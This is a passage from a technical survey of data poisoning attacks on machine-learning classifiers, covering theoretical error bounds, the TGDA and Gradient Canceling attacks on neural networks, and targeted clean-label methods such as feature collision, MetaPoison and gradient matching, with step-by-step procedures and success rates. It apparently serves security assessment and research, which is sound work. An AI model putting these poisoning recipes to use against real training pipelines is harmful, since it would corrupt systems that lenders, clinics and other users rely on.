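The limits so far depend on a particular loss function, but a much older result applies to every learning method, however much data or computing power it has. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li considered an adversary who controls a fixed share of the training examples and can choose both their inputs and labels. They proved that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if that share is less than e/(1 + e). In terms of the injection ratio, the condition is ε < e, so no method can guarantee an error below 3% against a 3% injection ratio.

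A simplified version of the argument uses 1,000 clean emails, of which 30 are identical messages from one sender. Those 30 are either all spam or all legitimate. The attacker adds 30 more copies with the opposite label. In both cases, the training set now has 30 copies marked as spam and 30 marked as legitimate, so no learning method can distinguish them. Whichever label the filter gives this message, it will be wrong about 3% of mail in one of the two cases.

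A filter that answers at random for this sender would be wrong about only 1.5% of mail in either world. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that, in general, randomising can halve the worst-case error, to ε/2, with a reasonable amount of training data. This settled a question open since 1999. A method that always gives the same answer to the same input can do almost as well if no single input is common in the data.

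An attacker who can also replace clean examples can do more damage in the worst case. According to Blanc, the lowest error that a non-random method can guarantee is then twice the share of the data that the attacker alters, so 6% for a 3% share. In practice, replacing examples may add little. When Lu and colleagues let Gradient Canceling replace randomly chosen MNIST images instead of adding to them, the drop in logistic regression's accuracy grew only from 22.97 to 23.10 points. An attacker who chose which images to remove might gain more.

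With a 3% ratio, a learner can keep its error close to 3% by choosing the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, if some available model fits the clean data perfectly and there is enough of it. Ordinary training minimises a smooth or convex loss instead, because finding that model is often computationally infeasible. Kearns and Li's result therefore does not guarantee that a 3% ratio causes at most a 3% error.

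In the one-weight example, one injected point at −2,300 made logistic regression misclassify all 1,000 clean points. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would have kept a positive weight and made one mistake instead of 1,000. On the filtered Enron data, a ratio of 3% caused a drop of 33 points, about ten times the theoretical limit. A shortage of data may explain part of this drop, because the Enron emails have more features than training examples.

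### The breakdown point

Statisticians describe the worst case with the breakdown point, the smallest poisoned share that lets an attacker move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for the mean and for least squares. It is 50% for the median, which an attacker can move arbitrarily far only by adding as many values as there are clean ones. Lu and colleagues' result is stronger because it shows that the attacker can choose exactly where the model ends up.

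A classifier can be vulnerable even if its breakdown point is high, because an attacker may not need to make a weight huge to change its predictions. In the one-weight example, moving the weight just below zero was enough.

### Attackers who cannot see the data

All these results assume a well-informed attacker. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) examines what an attacker can achieve without knowing the training data, its distribution or the learning algorithm. The attacker knows only what kind of distribution the data might follow. One motivation was privacy, since people might submit made-up data to stop a company from inferring their income or health.

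One measure of the damage is the loss of effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would be as informative as the poisoned dataset. The simplest attack spreads the injected points evenly over all possible values. If those values span a range of length 1, the bound shows no harm beyond simple dilution until more than half the data is injected.

A mimic attack is more effective. The attacker draws points from another distribution that could plausibly have been the real one, so the learner can't easily tell which points are genuine. Beatson and colleagues' bound on the effective sample size is

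n × (1 − 2λ)² / λ

where n is the total number of training examples and λ is the poisoned share. With 1,000 examples and λ = 40%, the 600 clean examples are worth no more than about 100. At λ = 50%, the result is zero. Half the data then points to one answer and half to another, and nothing shows which half is real. Below about 28%, the bound is no stronger than simple dilution.

Blind attacks therefore need a far larger share of the data than the attacks on MNIST or Enron. They also matter less to a learner with plenty of data, because it may still be accurate after losing 90% of its effective sample. But the bounds describe the best possible learner, and an ordinary one could do much worse.

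Keeping the data secret helps less if the attacker knows its distribution. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compared attackers who see the training sample with attackers who know only its distribution. They proved that a learner can cancel the first group's advantage by collecting a larger dataset and training on a random part of it, because an attacker who sees the whole dataset can't predict which examples the learner will use.

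This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that seeing the data makes an attacker of LASSO strictly stronger, because their result concerns a fixed algorithm and sample size, whereas Blanc and Valiant let the learner change both. The learner may need an impractical amount of data, though. In Blanc and Valiant's general guarantee, the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the number of examples the learner trains on, so training on 1,000 examples would require a dataset on the order of a trillion, before counting other factors. They show that a smaller but still substantial increase is unavoidable for some tasks, so secrecy may still provide some protection for a dataset of realistic size.

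## Raising the error of neural networks

Early injection attacks did so little damage to neural networks that the networks seemed naturally resistant. Later attacks did several times as much damage with the same number of points, so the networks had seemed resistant partly because the early attacks were weak.

### Why attacks on linear models weaken

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding one such unit to the one-slope model is enough to defeat an attack that worked before. With ten clean points at x = 1 and y = 1, two injected copies of (3, −3) lower the slope to −0.29, which gives the wrong sign for every clean point. Now let the model predict

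w · x + v · max(0, x − 2)

The new unit outputs zero for inputs below 2. Training can set w = 1 and v = −6, which fits every clean and injected point exactly. The prediction at x = 1 then stays at 1, however many copies of (3, −3) the attacker adds. To change it, the attacker has to inject points with conflicting labels at the same inputs as the clean data. With labels limited to −3, that takes four points at (1, −3) instead of two at (3, −3).

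When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabeled images as there were clean ones (ε = 100%), the accuracy of two small networks on MNIST fell by only 0.10 and 0.07 percentage points. They also chose points to maximise the loss during training, which is much easier to compute than the effect on test examples, but this raised the accuracy of their convolutional network from 99.13% to 99.55%. A network can have a high loss on the injected points and still classify new inputs correctly.

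Training a network also has no single solution. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the predictions, and many other solutions make different predictions. The random starting parameters and the order of the examples affect which solution training finds, so training may not reach the one the attacker chose.

Attackers can't compute the exact gradient of the bilevel problem either, because developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and network Hessians tend to be close to singular (impossible to invert). Attackers can approximate the inverse Hessian with a few steps of conjugate gradient, an iterative method, but the approximation gets worse as models grow. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, measured this on linear regression with 100 examples, where they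 could compute the exact answer. After three steps, the error was about 0.1% with 10 parameters and 30% with 500.

### TGDA: training a generator of poisoned images

In 2022, Lu and colleagues designed an attack for networks called Total Gradient Descent Ascent, or TGDA. Instead of adjusting each injected image separately, the attacker trains a second network, the generator, which turns clean images into poisoned ones:

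1. Train the defender's model on the clean data, and train the generator to reproduce clean images.
2. Give the generator some clean images with their labels. It outputs altered images, which keep the original labels.
3. Estimate how each of the generator's parameters affects the validation loss, including the indirect effect through the defender's training, and change the parameters to raise that loss.
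4. Train a working copy of the defender's model for 20 steps on the clean and altered images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 passes through the data.
6. Train a new model from scratch on the clean images and the final altered ones, and measure its accuracy.

The indirect effect in step 3 is the bilevel gradient, which the attacker approximates with conjugate gradient. The generator produces all the images at once, so the running time doesn't grow with ε. Against the convolutional network on MNIST, the attack took 75 hours, while the earlier attack, which optimised one point at a time, took 2,153 hours.

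At ε = 3%, or 1,260 injected images, TGDA lowered that network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a much deeper network with 18 layers, by 5.54 points. These drops roughly doubled the error rates, from 0.87% to 1.98% on MNIST and from 5.05% to 10.59% on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

First teaching the generator to reproduce clean images increased the drop for the convolutional network on MNIST from 0.41 to 1.11 points. It also made the poisoned images look much more like real ones.

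The attacker doesn't necessarily need to know which type of model the defender uses. Images crafted against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of a simpler, fully connected network by 1.47 points and that of logistic regression by 3.22 points. These drops were about as large as the drops from images crafted against each of those models, or larger. Images crafted against logistic regression, however, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. In this test, at least, an attacker who had to guess the model type did best by crafting images against the most complex model.

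Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally more robust than linear models, and that convolutional networks are more robust still. They said they would have liked accuracy to drop by far more than ε, but on the MNIST convolutional network it dropped by only about a third of ε.

### Gradient Canceling does much more damage

A year later, Lu and colleagues tried Gradient Canceling, which starts from a bad target model, on the same networks. They also tested ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 training photographs. The table gives the drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

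| Network and data | Attack | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TGDA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| | Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | Gradient Canceling, clipped images | 5.87 | 12.50 | 13.32 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TGDA | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| | Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | TGDA | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |
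| | Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

Gradient Canceling's advantage over TGDA is largest when the attacker has few points. On ResNet-18, it did about two and a half times as much damage as TGDA at ε = 3% but only slightly more at 100%.

Choosing a good target explains much of the improvement. TGDA's points changed the parameters of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their original size, but in a direction that lowered its accuracy by only 1.11 points. When Lu and colleagues overwrote the parameters directly, a change of 50% in a well-chosen direction lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. They used that corrupted network as the target for Gradient Canceling.

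The target also limits the accuracy drops in the table, so the results at ε = 100% are not an upper limit on the damage. On the MNIST network, the drop in accuracy levels off near 24 points because the target itself loses only 24.78. Changing the parameters by 100% instead of 50% would have produced a target with an accuracy of 13%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Lu and colleagues chose milder targets because worse ones have a higher τ, the minimum injection ratio for reaching them exactly.

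### The pixel range matters

As with logistic regression, much of the damage depends on pixel values that no normal image contains. When Lu and colleagues clipped the injected images to the normal pixel range, the loss of accuracy at ε = 3% shrank from 9.55 points to 5.87.

The clipped figure is the relevant one for most systems that accept image files, because a standard file can't store a pixel brighter than white. The larger figure could apply to systems that accept unchecked arrays of numbers from outsiders. Lu and colleagues give clipped results only for MNIST, so the drops of more than 13 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet may overstate what an attacker could do with valid images.

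Even with clipping, Gradient Canceling raised the MNIST convolutional network's error rate from 0.87% to 6.74%, about five times the increase TGDA caused. The earlier claim that networks resist injection therefore rested partly on weak attacks. The convolutional network had lost less accuracy than the fully connected one under TGDA, but it lost more under clipped Gradient Canceling, 5.87 percentage points against 3.25.

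The original claim is still partly true. With clipped images and the same budget, logistic regression lost 11.28 points, about twice as much as the convolutional network. But Lu and colleagues gave logistic regression a far worse target, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

The damage may also depend on the random seed. Lu and colleagues retrained every network from scratch but used the same seed for all the attacks, and they don't report how much the drops in accuracy vary between seeds. A different starting point could lead training away from the target and reduce the damage.

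### Cheaper gradients through training

Attacks that follow the bilevel gradient have improved too. Liao and colleagues replaced conjugate gradient in TGDA with an approximation called KFAC, which describes the curvature of each network layer separately, using two small matrices. For a layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, the exact table of second derivatives has about 378 billion entries, while the two matrices have 1.2 million in total. The attacker can invert these matrices directly instead of running an iterative method at every step. But KFAC ignores how the layers interact.

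These are the accuracy drops at ε = 3%, averaged over five runs:

| Model and data | TGDA | TGDA with KFAC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 points, 0.7 hours | 5.40 points, 0.4 hours |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.48 points, 7.3 hours | 3.99 points, 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 points, 21.5 hours | 3.44 points, 6.2 hours |

The better approximation did more damage in less time on all three models. A method that avoids second derivatives took about as long as KFAC but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.15 points. Computing the curvature therefore seems worthwhile, as long as it takes little compute.

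Liao and colleagues didn't test Gradient Canceling, so their results don't show that this attack is better. On a similar fully connected network, Gradient Canceling had lowered accuracy by 6.10 points with any pixel values and 3.25 with clipped images, so the two attacks may be similarly effective. Comparisons between papers are unreliable here. Lu and colleagues' original TGDA lowered the accuracy of a different convolutional network by 4.29 points on CIFAR-10, more than the improved version did in the table.

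### New poisoned points at every training step

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses all the points before training starts. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (final version December 2025) examines a much stronger attacker, who watches the model train and adds new points at every step. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi asked whether injected data could do as much harm as the false parameter updates that a malicious participant can send in federated learning.

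At each training step, the attacker reads the model's current parameters and uses similar data to estimate the gradient that the clean examples will produce. The attacker then computes a harmful gradient and searches for images whose gradient is as close to it as possible. Researchers originally developed this search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's private training images from the gradients their devices sent.

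The most effective harmful gradient was

g − z · σ

where g is the average clean gradient, σ is how much each of its components varies between examples, and z sets the size of the shift. This gradient pushes every parameter a little way in the same direction, rather than simply reversing the clean gradient.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the attack on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images, all with valid pixel values, made up 1% of each batch (the group of examples used for one update). With plain gradient descent, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in three of four runs. Limiting injected images to small changes from real photographs and stopping training early each made the attack less effective.

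The choice of training algorithm mattered even more. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each update, so the poisoned images couldn't shift the parameters far. With 1% poisoned images, the network's best accuracy under Adam was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. With 20%, the most harmful version lowered it to 61.2%, and the network needed 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. An attacker who could send gradients directly destroyed the model even under Adam, with a share of only 1%. Having to express the harmful gradient as images therefore weakened the attack considerably.

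The 1% also isn't comparable with the budgets in the other experiments. The attacker makes new images for every batch, so a full run of 50 passes would need about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean ones.

Bouaziz and colleagues call this "an impractical threat model for now" because the attacker needs to see the parameters and add data throughout training. The closest real case is probably collaborative training, in which participants receive the current model every round. For a company that collects a dataset and trains a model in private, the result is a worst case that an outsider has no obvious way to achieve.

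### Trying to silence ReLU units

An attack from September 2026 targets a known weakness of ReLU units. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output and gradient are always zero, so training no longer adjusts the weights that feed it. Engineers call this a dying ReLU, and a network that loses many units this way can become hard to train.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to raise a neural network's error with injected data. They first put a private copy of the network into a bad state, either by training it on 75 examples in a harmful order or by rearranging its weights. They then used gradient inversion to make images whose gradients matched those produced by examples of one digit in that state. They added 200 of these images, all labeled as that digit, to the 60,000 clean MNIST images, shuffled everything and trained a new network.

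After five passes through the data, a network trained on clean data was about 96% accurate. With the added images, accuracy was 86–88% for nine of the ten digits when Li and colleagues had created the bad state by ordering examples, and for eight of the ten when they had rearranged weights. The budget was ε = 0.33%, a ninth of what Gradient Canceling used for a similar drop.

The evidence for this attack is much weaker than the evidence for Gradient Canceling. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one small network. They compared the results only with clean training, so they did not show how 200 harmless extra images would have affected accuracy. They also did not measure the number of silent units, so it is unclear whether the attack works the way they intended.

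The size of the drop suggests another explanation, which is that the attack may have made the network stop recognising one digit rather than making it worse in general. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test set, so a network that is 96% accurate on nine digits and never recognises the tenth would score about 86%. The published accuracies are for all digits together, so they don't show whether this happened.

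Some of the networks also recovered within the five passes. In one condition, accuracy stayed at 86–87% for four passes, then rose to 94–95% in the fifth. Adding 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, did less lasting damage than adding 200 for one digit, and accuracy returned to about the clean level. Even the clean network was still short of the 98% that Lu and colleagues' fully connected network reached on MNIST. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have undone more of the damage.

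### When only the last layer is trained

Many developers take a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset, keep its parameters fixed, and train only a new final layer on their own examples. The fixed part is called a feature extractor because it turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, that the final layer uses.

Fixing the feature extractor restores the conditions that make linear models easier to attack. The final layer is a linear classifier, so its training loss is convex, and the extractor can't adapt to isolate the injected points. Lu and colleagues point out that their theory, including the formula for τ, applies directly when features replace inputs.

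The remaining difficulty is that the attacker submits images, not features. One approach is to choose a bad final layer, calculate which features would cancel the clean gradient there, and then search for images that produce those features. The numbers are more favorable than in an attack on the whole network. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values. There may still be no valid image with the required features, and the attacker needs access to the extractor or a close copy. Many developers use public extractors, which makes that easy. (Among the earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite is a paper on this setting, *Indiscriminate data poisoning attacks on pre-trained feature extractors*.)

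Good features can offset some of this risk, as Suya and colleagues' test with trucks and ships suggests. But developers often use a ready-made feature extractor because they have few examples of their own, so an attacker needs few images to reach a given poisoning ratio.

If the developer goes on to adjust the whole network, training has many solutions again and the linear theory no longer guarantees anything.

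### From small image sets to larger systems

Size alone doesn't seem to make a network safer. At ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of both ResNets by more than 13 points, compared with 9.55 for the small MNIST network. The ResNets' tasks were also harder, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from the data. But the attack still worked on a 34-layer network trained on 100,000 images.

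LAION-400M has 4,000 times as many images as TinyImageNet, so an injection ratio of 3% would mean 12 million poisoned images. The $60 purchase of expired domains would have given an attacker about 40,000, or 0.01%. The lowest ratio at which Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling on networks was 0.8%, which lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. That result and the 9.55-point drop at 3% suggest a loss of a little over 3 points for each 1% of injected data. If the same proportion held at 0.01%, the loss would be about 0.03 points, too small for most tests to detect. No experiment has confirmed that it holds at such a low ratio, but a large drop in overall accuracy from so few images would be surprising.

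The amount of computation needed is becoming a less reliable barrier to poisoning neural networks. It kept Bouaziz and colleagues from testing larger models and datasets, and in 2022 Lu and colleagues still considered deep networks computationally demanding to poison. Liao and colleagues have since run their KFAC method on BERT, a language model with more than 100 million parameters. They used it to clean up noisy training data, not to poison it, but both tasks require computing a gradient through training.

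The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are harder to extend to large systems. Lu and colleagues assume that an attacker using Gradient Canceling knows the network's design and the clean data, which they admit may not always be realistic. TGDA's images transferred between small models on MNIST, but this is weak evidence that they would work against a large private system with its own data filters and training schedule.

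The results apply best to systems like those in the experiments, such as an image classifier that a company trains on 10,000 customer photographs. At ε = 3%, an attacker adds 300 photographs, which one determined person could upload. If that person also knows the model and most of the data, accuracy could plausibly fall by several points. The company can check by running Gradient Canceling on its own classifier, using valid images.

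## Forcing a wrong prediction on one chosen input

An attacker who wants a wrong prediction on only one input can sometimes get it by injecting a single training point, even if the model trains on thousands of clean ones. The attack has to change the model only near that input, where there may be little clean data, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Raising the overall error is harder because the attacker has to change predictions on many inputs at once, and the clean data counteract each change.

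Suppose a model trained with squared loss has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. All 1,000 clean points are at (1, 0) with the label 1. The attacker wants a negative prediction at (1, 1), and injects one point there with the label −1. Training sets w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, which fits all 1,001 points exactly, so the predictions for the clean points don't change. One injected point would be enough even with a million clean points at (1, 0). But if 50 of the clean points were at (1, 1), the attacker would need to inject 51. The number of clean points that resemble the chosen input matters more here than the injection ratio.

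The simplest targeted attack is to submit the chosen input as a training point with the wrong label. This fails if a person checks the labels, so most research on image classifiers uses clean-label points, whose labels are correct. For example, to make the model classify a certain fish as a dog, the attacker slightly alters some photographs of dogs and keeps their label, "dog".

### Feature collision

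A network's last layer classifies an image from its features alone, and two images can have almost the same features even if they look different to a person. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to craft training images. The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, b, and looks for an image x that minimises

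‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives an image's features and t is the photograph of the fish. The first term moves x's features toward the fish's features, the second keeps x looking like the dog, and β sets the balance. A person labels the result "dog", but its features are those of the fish. When the last layer learns to call those features "dog", it usually calls the fish a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs. They retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one crafted image (ε = 0.06%). They attacked each of 1,099 test images separately, and every attack worked. Overall accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 points. Koh and Liang's earlier attack, based on influence functions, had worked 57% of the time on the same task.

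The perfect score depends on favorable conditions. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the crafted one. The attacker also has to know the network's parameters, but doesn't need to know the training data.

One image isn't enough if the developer fine-tunes the whole network, starting from the existing parameters and adjusting every layer. When Shafahi and colleagues did this with a small network on CIFAR-10, the early layers changed until the crafted image's features were back among those of its own class. To counter this, they used many different base images and blended the chosen image into each at 30% opacity. With 50 such images, about 0.1% of the training set, they got the network to classify birds as dogs about 60% of the time.

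Later versions surround the chosen image's features with crafted images instead of placing them all at one spot. The first was convex polytope, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). Goldblum and colleagues explain that bullseye polytope also puts the chosen image at the centre, which makes the attack more reliable.

### MetaPoison

Feature collision works badly when the developer trains from scratch, because the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the bilevel problem and made it manageable by following only two training updates at a time:

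1. Train 24 private copies of the network from different random starts, each to a different stage of training.
2. From each copy, simulate two training updates on data that include the crafted images.
3. Measure how far each updated copy is from giving the chosen input the wrong label, and average the results.
4. Differentiate that average back through the two updates, and adjust the crafted images' pixels within a set limit.
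5. Train each copy a little further, restarting any that have finished, and repeat from step 2 about 60 times.

The attacker needs many copies because the developer's random start is unknown. Images crafted with a single copy were ineffective.

When the developer fine-tuned an existing network, about 25 altered images out of 50,000 (0.05%) were enough for a 100% success rate. The attack needed far more altered images when the developer trained a network from scratch. With 500, a poisoned share of λ = 1%, it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design, and the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with λ = 0.5%.

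Huang and colleagues found the same method much less effective at raising the overall error, which increased by only a few percentage points. They suggest that trying to cause errors on many images at once puts too many constraints on the crafted images.

An attacker doesn't have to get every crafted image into the training set. In one test, 500 images picked at random from a crafted set of 5,000 worked better than a full set of 500 crafted together. A filter that removes some of the crafted images at random may therefore do little more than reduce their number.

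Strictly speaking, these experiments modify data rather than inject it, because the crafted images replace their originals. Xu and colleagues consider replacing points notably easier than adding them, but Lu and colleagues found almost no difference when they tried both with Gradient Canceling on MNIST.

### Gradient matching

If the attacker could submit the chosen image with the wrong label, training on it would push the parameters in a certain direction. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, crafted correctly labelled images that together push in the same direction. The attacker takes one trained network with parameters θ and adjusts the images to maximise the cosine similarity between

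∇θ ℓ((t, wrong label), θ) and Σⱼ ∇θ ℓ((xⱼ, yⱼ), θ)

The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Several images can match the chosen image's gradient together, even if none matches it alone. For example, if the chosen image's gradient is (2, 2), two images with gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 2) match it when added together.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole training loss stays within 90 degrees of the attacker's gradient, and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the loss for the wrong answer. The attacker matches the gradients at only one set of parameters, but training passes through many, so the condition may not always hold. In the run they measured, the similarity between the two gradients stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data.

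The attacker needs to know the network's design, but not its random initial weights or the full training set. With this method, crafting images for ImageNet took less than four hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 500 days or more with MetaPoison.

On CIFAR-10, with λ = 1% and training from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison, 3.75% for bullseye polytope and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

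That 0.05% is a larger change than it seems, because all the altered images come from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half a class. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 1% of the dataset is a tenth of a class. An assessor should therefore estimate what share of a single class an outsider could supply.

### When the developer trains differently

Developers usually shift, crop and flip images at random during training, a practice called data augmentation. Geiping and colleagues' attack worked every time without augmentation and 32.5% of the time when only the developer used it. Its success rate rose to 91% when the attacker also applied random shifts and flips while crafting the images.

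Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much earlier attacks depended on such details. They reproduced each attack's original set-up, then changed one part at a time and ran 100 trials with randomly chosen images:

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% |
| Network pretrained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and with augmentation | 51% | 12% |
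| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Developer's network differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
| Chosen image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

(The paper also gives 19% for convex polytope in the second row.) The original attack papers tested few images and often only one pair of classes, so this fragility was easy to miss.

The last row matters for physical objects. An attacker may want a system to overlook a particular car, but the camera will never take the exact photograph the attacker used. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024) reports that matching the size of the gradient as well as its direction works much better on new views of an object, so a flipped image is a weak test of what a newer attack could do.

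Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran the attacks under common rules, with pixel changes of at most 8. The poisoned share was 1% for CIFAR-10 and 0.25% for TinyImageNet:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer only, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
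| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

The TinyImageNet column rests on 25 trials per attack, too few to separate 44% from 32%.

Gradient matching's 26% success rate is an average over three networks. The images were crafted against ResNet-18 and succeeded 45% of the time on that network, but only 8% of the time on VGG11, an older design. When Geiping and colleagues crafted images against all three designs at once, success on VGG11 rose to 35%. Keeping the network's design secret therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can guess a few likely candidates.

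The share of training data that is poisoned doesn't alone determine whether an attack succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the feature collision attack rose from 46% to 78%.

They also checked how many images one outsider might supply by counting the sources of the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class. No source provided more than 14 images. Even an attacker who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would control 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the budget Geiping and colleagues used to reach 80%.

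Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. In October 2026, Han and colleagues evaluated their defence against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, which they chose as representative clean-label attacks.

### Some inputs are much easier to flip

An average success rate hides large differences between inputs. Shafahi and colleagues saw this in 2018 when they tried to get a network to classify airplanes as frogs. They succeeded with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of those that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

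Xu and colleagues (posted September 2025, revised 2026) measured how much the success rate varies between attacks. They took 100 test images of airplanes from CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching, with λ = 1%, to target each of the nine wrong labels for every image. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but few were close to that average. In 59% of the attacks, all eight networks gave the targeted label, while 17% of the attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time.

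To predict which inputs are vulnerable without running an attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and checked their predictions for each test image after every pass through the data. An image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of those checks in which the prediction was correct. The networks often misclassify a low-EPA image or change their prediction for it, which suggests that a small amount of poisoning could change the prediction.

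For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded on 94% of the 50 images with the lowest EPA and 47% of the 50 with the highest. The clean model already misclassified some of the low-EPA images, so the attack didn't cause part of this gap. Xu and colleagues ran a second test in which they retrained only the last layer. They avoided the earlier problem by keeping only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope then succeeded on 95% of the low-EPA images and 50% of the high-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 28% and 1%.

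The finished model's confidence is a poor substitute for EPA when judging how vulnerable an input is. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that the clean model classified with average confidence above 99%. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on the group with an EPA of 0.925.

For dogs, a class that is easy to attack, EPA mattered more when the budget was smaller. Success was 96% on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA ones when λ was 1%, but 26% and 66% when λ was 0.1%. A larger budget doesn't necessarily make a resistant image easy to attack, though. In another test, raising λ from 1% to 5% increased success on the ten hardest images only from 64% to 73%.

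An attack's chance of success also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. For the ships tested, attacks succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues estimate this difficulty with the poisoning distance, δ, the smallest single gradient step on the clean model's parameters that produces the chosen wrong label. Computing δ for all nine wrong labels of one image takes about a second. In eight of the ten classes, the easiest label had a smaller average δ than the hardest. The reachability threshold, τ, also ranked the two labels correctly in eight classes.

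EPA is better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary inputs. Across 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, though it was −0.51 for bullseye polytope. EPA failed on TinyImageNet. For one pair of classes, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to the small number of training images per class, 500, which makes the networks' predictions erratic during training.

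### Choosing which inputs to test

Which inputs the assessor should test depends on what the attacker wants. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe. This attacker can't switch to an easier suitcase, so the assessor should test images of objects that someone would have a reason to disguise. An attacker who only needs to get any one of a thousand malicious files past a detector can pick the easiest, so the assessor should test the inputs with the lowest EPA among those that the clean model gets right.

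Xu and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's success on the inputs that are hardest to attack, to avoid overstating its power. This suits comparisons between attacks, but it could mislead someone judging whether a system is safe, because an attack that fails on those inputs may still work on many others. They also recommend that defenders give the most vulnerable inputs extra protection, such as manual inspection.

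A random sample is still worth including because EPA can rank inputs badly. For each input, the assessor should try several wrong labels, or at least the one with the smallest δ, and retrain several times. Testing a budget small enough that the attack sometimes fails also helps, because at larger budgets every input may look equally vulnerable.

An attack must be tested on many inputs to show that it rarely succeeds. If it fails on all ten randomly chosen inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If it fails on 100 out of 100, the upper limit is about 3%, though a different attack could succeed more often.

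## Biasing predictions for groups, numbers and recommendations

Some attackers care which way a model errs. They may want a lender to refuse one group of applicants, a clinic's software to recommend doses that are too high, or a shop to promote one product. In the bilevel problem, these attackers replace the average test loss with a measure of the outcome they want, and the defender trains as before.

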